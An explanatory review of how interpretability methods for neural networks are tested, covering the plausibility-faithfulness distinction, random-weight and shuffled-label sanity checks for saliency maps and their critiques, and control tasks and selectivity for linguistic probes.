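# Evaluating interpretability methods with basic intuitions, controls and random baselines

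## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and machine translation. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. These rules are spread across millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts bit by bit. Researchers have built many methods for describing a network in a form people can read, such as a picture, a diagram or a sentence. They have also found that several of these methods give convincing results on untrained networks, so testing the methods has become its own line of research.

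When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers call a layer's activations a representation when they treat them as an encoding of the input. In a language model, each token (a word or word fragment) starts as an embedding, which is a vector from a lookup table, and each layer then computes a new vector for it.

### The main kinds of method

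An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. For an image classifier, a common method computes how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel and displays the result as a heat map over the image. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), notes that such a map does not show how the network processes the parts it highlights.

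A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might train one to predict each word's part of speech from the sixth layer's activations. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the layer holds enough information to recover parts of speech, though the network may never use that information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into smaller pieces without labels from the researcher. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an SAE takes in a vector of N numbers and rebuilds it from a longer list of M numbers, under a constraint that keeps most of the list at zero. Each entry in that list is called a latent. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent and often interpret it as one concept.

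Other methods interfere with the network's computation. Ablation removes or zeroes a part of the network. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network produced for a different input. The change in the output indicates how much that part mattered. Experiments like these can support a claim about a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly carries out a given behaviour.

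Other methods produce explanations in plain English. Researchers may have a language model describe what an SAE latent responds to, or train one to take an activation vector as input and answer questions about it.

### No answer key

Researchers can score an image classifier by comparing its answers with labels that people have supplied, but explanations come with no such labels. Researchers can read every number in a network, but they want a shorter, higher-level account of what those numbers do, such as "it recognised the cat by its ears", and nothing in the numbers identifies the correct account. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers therefore fall back on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models.

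*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Comparing an explanation with the reasons a person would give has the same flaw, because it measures agreement with what the model ought to do, and a faithful explanation must also reflect the model's mistakes.

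An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge.

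Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking image can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it depicts the network faithfully. They retell the example of a neuron that responds to random static. A method that searches for this neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it most strongly. They advise being more suspicious of a result the more intuitive it feels.

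Numerical scores can also mislead when they measure something other than the intended quality. One way to grade explanations is by how well they help people decide which of a model's answers to trust. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that does well on this test, even though its explanations have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The system highlights random content words from the text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the nicer-looking highlights. Barez and colleagues still list a related problem in 2026. Researchers often show that an explanation is understandable but pay less attention to whether it is faithful, and many never compare their method with simple alternatives such as random activations.

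### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos's main remedy is the one Karl Popper prescribed for science in general, which is to state a claim so that some possible result would refute it. Their example is feature-selective neurons, which respond to some particular thing, such as curves. No experiment could refute the claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since some might turn up by chance and nobody has said how many. A better prediction is that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy.

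The strongest version of Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The researcher then compares that drop with the drop from removing a pattern of activity spread across many neurons, which gives evidence about whether the network relies more on single neurons or on the wider pattern. Leavitt and Morcos add that, for every method above, the experimenter must be able to tell whether a result comes from the network or from the method.

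Lee and colleagues (2026) also asked for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judged that many current accounts of network mechanisms fall short. Reproducibility is already a problem for SAEs. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that SAEs with different random starting points can learn different features.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

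In a famous case from neuroscience, a method found structure where there was none. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, alternating with periods of rest, and asked it to determine what emotion the people were feeling. They then used a standard analysis to compare the signal during photographs with the signal during rest in each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a statistically significant difference, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

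The problem was the number of tests. The analysis counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries. That standard is strict for a single voxel, but across 8,064 independent voxels of pure noise, about eight would pass on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^8064, which is more than 99.9%. A typical scan has around 130,000 voxels. In real scans, neighbouring voxels also share noise, partly because the software smooths the image. False alarms therefore tend to clump, so the common practice of ignoring very small clusters gives poor protection against them.

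Standard corrections for multiple comparisons tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests. When Bennett and colleagues applied them, no active voxels remained, even with the permitted error rate raised to 25%. Every major software package included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the 2010 journal version, which has the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues checked the relevant 2008 papers in the journal NeuroImage and found that 193 of 260 used a correction.

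The salmon served as a null model, a system that lacks the structure in question, so a sound method should find nothing in it. The same experiment is much easier to run on neural networks. A researcher can keep a network's architecture, fill it with random weights and run the same analysis. A baseline is a score that a result should beat, and a random baseline is the score a method gets when the network, the labels or part of the method is random.

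*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of attribution maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches that yielded plausible explanations for random networks. It also describes a small experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The experimenters gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and found activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, as it did in the dead salmon study. In harder cases, the effect is far above chance in both trained and random networks. The same correction won't remove it, because the effect is real even though training didn't cause it.

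For those cases the paper proposes a direct comparison. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, counts the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and reports

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest value this can take is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### One result, three possible causes

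Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from one layer of a language model with high accuracy. The network may have learned something about grammar, but the probe's own learning or regularities in the data could also explain the result. The probe was trained on labelled examples, and if it is flexible enough, it may have learned the task by itself. Researchers gauge this possibility with a measure called selectivity. As for regularities in the data, "the" is nearly always a determiner in English and "of" a preposition, so a probe can get many answers right from any encoding that keeps words distinguishable, even a random one. Both are confounds, which are causes other than the one the researcher claims that could produce the same result.

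*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this experiment. The experimenters trained a probe for each layer of BERT, using 500 sentences. At every layer, the probe beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. Only the middle layers clearly beat 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and by a much smaller margin. Much of the information about the tags was already in the token embeddings and remained after passing through random layers.

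Other methods share this problem with probes. Lee and colleagues describe a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article, and a neuron whose activation causes that choice. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may detect either doctors or men. Detecting doctors would mean that the model infers gender from profession, a bias that detecting men would not imply. Switching the neuron off would not show which one it detects, since the article would change either way. The researcher needs an input that distinguishes the two, such as a sentence about a man with a different job.

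### What a failure and a pass can establish

Researchers often call tests of this kind sanity checks. They apply when a researcher infers from a method's output that training gave a network some structure. If the method clearly gives the same output for even one system without that structure, the inference does not hold, though its conclusion may still be true. For example, BERT's outer layers do carry information about parts of speech, but the failed comparison means that high probe accuracy in those layers is not evidence that training put the information there.

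Passing a control rules out only one alternative explanation. BERT's middle layers score higher than the random copies, so the architecture and the text alone do not explain their scores. But the probe might still rely on something correlated with part of speech, such as word frequency, and later layers might never use the information. Ruling out those possibilities requires different controls. For this reason, the same paper calls the removal of dead-salmon results "a low bar". Even an explanation that passes every control may fit the evidence no better than an incompatible one, which is the problem of identifiability.

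Jacovi and Goldberg noticed a similar imbalance. One counterexample can disprove a method's faithfulness, while a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs, perhaps all of them. They argued that because an explanation simplifies the network, the two will always disagree on some inputs, so researchers who reject a method over any counterexample will end up rejecting every method they test. They called for graded measures of how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. Their objection is strongest against counterexamples that rely on unusual inputs. It is much weaker against a failure on a random network, because a method that gives the same explanation with and without training does not reflect anything the network learned.

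## Attribution maps tested on networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution maps for image classifiers by randomizing the network's weights and, separately, by training the network on random labels. They reasoned that a map that explains a network should change in both cases. The maps from some widely used methods barely changed. Researchers have since argued about how to run the tests and how much a failure proves.

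### How a gradient map works

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let S(x) be the score of the chosen class on an image x. The common heat map described earlier is a gradient map, which gives each pixel i the derivative ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the score changes with that pixel's brightness. Software computes all these derivatives in one backward pass, which starts from the score and works back through the layers to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's derivative.

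For a toy network with two inputs and S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights changes the map, so the plain gradient should pass a test that randomizes them. But on real networks its maps look like scattered dots, and researchers have invented many variants that look better.

Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation discards negative derivatives at each of these units during the backward pass. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small images called feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part, which forms a coarse blob. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that blob by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover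 fine detail.

Other variants multiply the gradient by the image itself. Gradient × Input does so directly. Integrated Gradients first averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

### Randomising the weights

In cascading randomisation, the experimenter computes a map from the trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computes the map again. The experimenter then randomises each lower layer in turn, recomputing the map each time, until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.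 In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

The team compared the maps by eye and with four similarity measures. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One version uses the signed pixel scores and the other uses their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of local edges. For calibration, the team compared 50 gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

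The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however many layers the team randomised, and were almost unchanged when the team randomised single layers. For example, when the team applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

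For Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the values kept their signs, but it stayed well above zero when absolute values were used. The outline of a bird also remained visible in the maps after many randomization steps. Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed among the most similar to the originals, along with those from the two methods that failed.

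*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a newer run, on 565 ImageNet photographs, that leaves out Guided Backpropagation. The table gives the average similarity between maps from the trained network and maps from a copy with random weights in every convolutional and linear layer. The copy's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, kept their trained values.

| Method | VGG-16, unsigned rank correlation | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, unsigned rank correlation | ResNet-50, HOG |
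|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 | constant map | constant map |

LRP-ε is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. KernelSHAP divides the image into regions and estimates how much each region adds to the score. Its row shows how much two measures can differ on the same maps. On VGG-16, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation are almost unrelated, but the HOG similarity is 0.868 because KernelSHAP derives its regions from the image, so their boundaries don't change when the network's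 weights are randomised.

### Shuffling the labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not be about the link between scan and diagnosis.

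Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see. Someone looking at one of these maps alone could easily mistake it for an explanation of a working classifier.

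### The edge detector

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without needing training data or a network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps and found a striking resemblance, especially to Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. People would also expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so a map that highlights the outline seems to confirm that the network is working properly.

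They traced one possible cause in a network small enough to analyse by hand. It slides a single 3×3 filter w over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The derivative of its output l with respect to pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σₖ Σₘ a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The pattern of active units around a pixel therefore fixes its value on the map. Within an even patch of sky every pixel has the same pattern and gets the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up, whether or not anyone has trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues offered only as a guess that something similar happens in deep networks.

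Methods that multiply the gradient by the input preserve the shape of an MNIST digit for a simpler reason. The background of the image is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. When the team multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the input still dominated the result.

A method can pass the randomisation test and still produce maps that show the image's edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad maps change a great deal under cascading randomisation but end up resembling the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

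### How much depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight that digit, but a random network also responds to it because nothing else is in the image, so the two maps can agree even when the method works correctly. Many ImageNet images raise the same problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

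In the language of causal inference, the task is a confound. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images the experimenter tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to compare maps across several tasks. If E(x, M) is the map for image x and network M, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · [E(x, Mₜ) − E(x, M′)],

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test uses only natural tasks. One artificial task is enough to make the sum differ from zero.

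They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, half of the digits were missing half their shape, and the network had to distinguish damaged digits from whole ones. In another, some images contained a rectangle or an empty circle alongside the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. A third task placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the example maps for all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different results for trained and random networks. In the last two tasks, it highlighted the object relevant to the task, as did the plain gradient.

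So Guided Backpropagation is not insensitive to the weights in general, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failing the check does not show such insensitivity. This corrects the 2018 paper, which called some methods independent of the model. It is less helpful to someone with a single map of an ordinary photograph, if a random network would have produced nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the network, but they worry that once the tasks vary, the test becomes too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

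### Why text gives different results

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran cascading randomisation on Inception and on a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. They used two forms of Integrated Gradients, the usual "global" one and a "local" one without the multiplier (x − x̄).

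On images, the multiplier kept the object's shape visible in the global maps as layers were randomized. The local maps, which lack the multiplier, looked random from the third layer on and had about half the SSIM of the global maps. On text, both kinds of map changed immediately, and the median cosine similarity between maps before and after randomization was close to zero.

The way text maps are computed explains this result. Integrated Gradients gives a score to each of the hundreds of entries in a token's embedding. People can't interpret that many scores, so the software adds them up into one score per token. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, which removes most of the multiplier's influence. Embeddings also lack the outlines that a photograph has and that the usual image map displays pixel by pixel.

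Part of the contrast comes from the choice of metric, though. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation instead, it dropped to around zero for both, even for the global image maps. In the 2018 experiments, signed rank correlation had also fallen to zero while the bird stayed visible, but unsigned rank correlation and SSIM reflected the surviving outline. The averages also came from small samples of about ten inputs.

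### Noise scores well, and good maps should change only in part

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) first took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the patches that each map ranked highest with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's output fell. The output should fall steeply if a map has found the important regions. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. This contradicted the results of cascading randomisation, where Guided Backpropagation and LRP had come out worse.

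One cause is the similarity measure. For patches A and B of two maps, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and only C₂ remains on top of the second fraction, so the product is tiny. The test takes low similarity as a good sign, which means that a method returning random dots gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so the plain gradient has an unearned advantage.

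Binder and colleagues also argued that faithful maps ought to keep some of their structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, and the grass should stay unimportant. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain equal numbers of activations, every activation in the stronger group is at least K times as large as every activation in the weaker one, and the next layer's weights are random with mean zero. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more follows the tail of a Cauchy distribution. For K = 10, it is at most about 3%.

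Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The network was doing much the same thing as before, so a faithful map should have changed little. A noisy map would have done better on the randomisation test, because the test rewards maps that change.

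These arguments are convincing for networks that are random only at the top. They are much weaker when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain to preserve anything. Every layer was random in the X-ray example, so these arguments do not excuse it. The objection about noise applies at every stage of randomization. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion also has a weakness, since blurring patches of an image produces inputs unlike any the network was trained on. Remove-and-retrain tests are one attempt to address this.

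They advised using the test only as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects the map, and no longer ranking methods by their scores. An earlier paper, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), had already shown that a small change can be enough to pass. It compares the gradients for all the labels instead of only the chosen one, and sets features to zero where they seem irrelevant. With that change, Gradient × Input and LRP both passed. The change may improve the maps, but a pass alone cannot show that it does.

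### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) sorts the complaints into three groups. The first is preprocessing. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which is the part of an Integrated Gradients map that changes most, and rescaling each map by its smallest and largest values lets a few extreme pixels distort the comparison. The second is the order of the layers, since randomising from the top leaves trained layers feeding the random ones. The third is the test's tendency to favour noisy maps.

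Their first revision, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages the maps from about 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. Noise had made gradient methods look better by lowering their SSIM scores. Averaging removes much of that noise, and those scores rose sharply, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains part of the original differences but apparently not most of them.

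The second, Efficient MPRT, drops the pairwise comparison. It sorts the values of a map into bins, computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ from the share pᵢ of values in each bin, and reports

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

The score is based on the reasoning that a fully random network gives disordered outputs, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered too. Guided Backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 ranking. No method scored best across all the networks and datasets.

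That reversal deserves some caution because a histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. A map's highlights could move from the bird to the branch without changing its entropy, or the map could keep the bird's outline and gain entropy from speckle. Efficient MPRT therefore measures something different from what Adebayo and colleagues intended. It does treat meaningless maps better than the original test did, since random maps ranked lower, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below the random maps.

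Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gave stable results under small disturbances and reacted to large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original MPRT scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings, Smooth MPRT between 0.53 and 0.69, and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. In every setting, at least one of the revisions scored higher than the original, though often only slightly.

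Binder and colleagues found that every method's maps changed at least somewhat under randomisation, and concluded that all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the check, which they wanted to keep. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change in Guided Backpropagation. Much of the disagreement is about how much change is enough to pass, and neither paper sets a threshold. If any change counts, the yes-or-no check excludes almost no methods.

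### How researchers use the test now

Studies are now expected to report a randomisation check alongside other evidence. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution maps, with one item for a randomisation check and another for measures of faithfulness and stability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same requirement to written descriptions of a network's activations.

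Guided Backpropagation is still used for comparison. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) ran it on VGG-16 at an early layer chosen to suit it, and its most highly rated pixel fell on the right object 88% of the time, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for random maps. A method that only traces outlines may also score well on this kind of test, which doesn't measure whether maps depend on the network's weights. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 image networks and found that pretraining made maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently align them better with the regions experts had marked.

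*Playing the Network Backward* applies the test to its own new method, which treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes through the network. The basic form of the method does badly. On ViT-B/16, an image network built from transformer layers, its maps from before and after randomisation have an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method tested. The routes change almost as much as they would between two unrelated random networks, so the backward calculation does depend on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the method reduces the routes to one number per pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that such a map is still inadequate for finding faults in a network.

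In the same experiments, a map could pass the randomisation test and still do poorly at finding the pixels the network relied on. On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient had a similarity of −0.003 after randomisation, as good a result as the test allows. The paper also reports a test that removes each map's top-ranked pixels and tracks the class score, where a lower score means the map found pixels the network relied on. Over the first 20% of pixels, the plain gradient scored 8.08, the worst of the 11 entries in the main comparison. The basic game method did worse on the randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.454, but better on pixel removal, with a score of 6.97.

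## Probes tested on random labels

Adebayo and colleagues retrained whole networks on shuffled labels to see whether attribution maps would change. Random labels can also test a probe, but then only the probe is trained on them and the network stays fixed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a probe a second time, on random labels, to gauge how much it can learn by itself.

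### Building a control task

In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, the real task is to predict each word's tag from the vector that one layer computes for it. They used a standard collection of English sentences labelled with 45 possible tags. To build the control task, they drew one of these tags at random for each word type (distinct word). "Dog" might become an adverb and "quickly" a determiner. Every occurrence of "dog" then keeps the adverb label in both training and test sentences, whatever role the word plays. They drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so both tasks have the same possible answers in similar proportions.

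In symbols, if C(v) is the label drawn for word type v, the correct output for a sentence x₁, …, x_T is C(x₁), …, C(x_T). Grammar, meaning and spelling are no help in predicting C, and learning the label for "dog" gives no clue to the label for "cat". The probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall the label that went with it in training. It can only guess at words that never occurred in training, so the highest accuracy it can expect is

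s + (1 − s) · c,

where s is the share of test words whose type occurred in training and c is the accuracy of guessing on the others. If s were 0.95 and c were 0.1, the ceiling would be 0.955.

The test depends on each word keeping the same random label everywhere it appears. If the experimenters shuffled labels across individual occurrences of a word, "dog" could be labelled an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next. Memorising labels would then be useless on new sentences, and even a probe with a huge capacity to memorise would score at chance.

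Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "the dog barked", the parent of "dog" is "barked". Because the probe must choose a word instead of a tag, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

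### Selectivity

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings and, above that, two layers that take the rest of the sentence into account. On layer 1, just above the embeddings, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which gives

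97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0.

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, which gives

97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The hidden layer adds only 0.1 points on real tags but more than 21 points on random ones, so the small gain may come from memorising words. Low selectivity shows only that the probe had the capacity to memorise the real tags, and doesn't prove that it did. Even the linear probe has plenty of capacity to memorise, since it got 71% of the random labels right.

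The table gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity, which is the first minus the second. Small mismatches in the subtraction come from rounding. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Default settings | With dropout of 0.4 | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
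| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

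Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-hidden-layer probe lost 0.1 points of accuracy and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was especially useful for dependencies. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependencies. It probably helped because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both hidden-layer probes for parts of speech, but helped the bilinear dependency probe a lot.

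The choice of probe is harder for dependencies. The probe with two hidden layers finds 93.9% of parents and the more selective bilinear probe only 89.0%, so the bilinear probe could miss information that ELMo encodes less directly. Hewitt and Liang accepted that researchers might prefer the less selective probe in such a case.

Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) ran the same control on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. Their probe, which also had one hidden layer, scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33. This is not directly comparable with the 4.5 on ELMo, because they used 17 tags instead of 45 and stopped training on the control task after as many steps as the real task had taken, which may have left the probe less time to memorise.

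### A reversal between two layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from its layer 2. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, which scored 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2. But selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 between the two layers, because accuracy on the control task fell by six points. The one-hidden-layer probe showed the same pattern, with selectivity rising from 4.5 to 8.8.

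They suggested that it is easier to tell which word a vector stands for in layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings. Knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech, so layer 1 could give higher accuracy without encoding parts of speech any better. The evidence from dependencies is mixed. The bilinear probe was more accurate on layer 1 (89.7% against 84.5%) and slightly more selective there (6.7 against 6.2), but the one-hidden-layer probe was more selective on layer 2.

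### The case for the strongest probe

Choosing probes by selectivity means favouring those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They defined the aim of probing as measuring how much information a vector R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

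H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data is, in expectation, at least as high. This loss is the mean of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label. Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the label. A better probe gives a closer bound, so deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse.

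Pimentel and colleagues proved that, under this definition, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT. Computing vectors from a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. The computation also loses no information if every word in every sentence gets a different vector, which is almost certain with continuous numbers, because someone could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. BERT's vectors thus hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, so the probe would only measure a fact about English.

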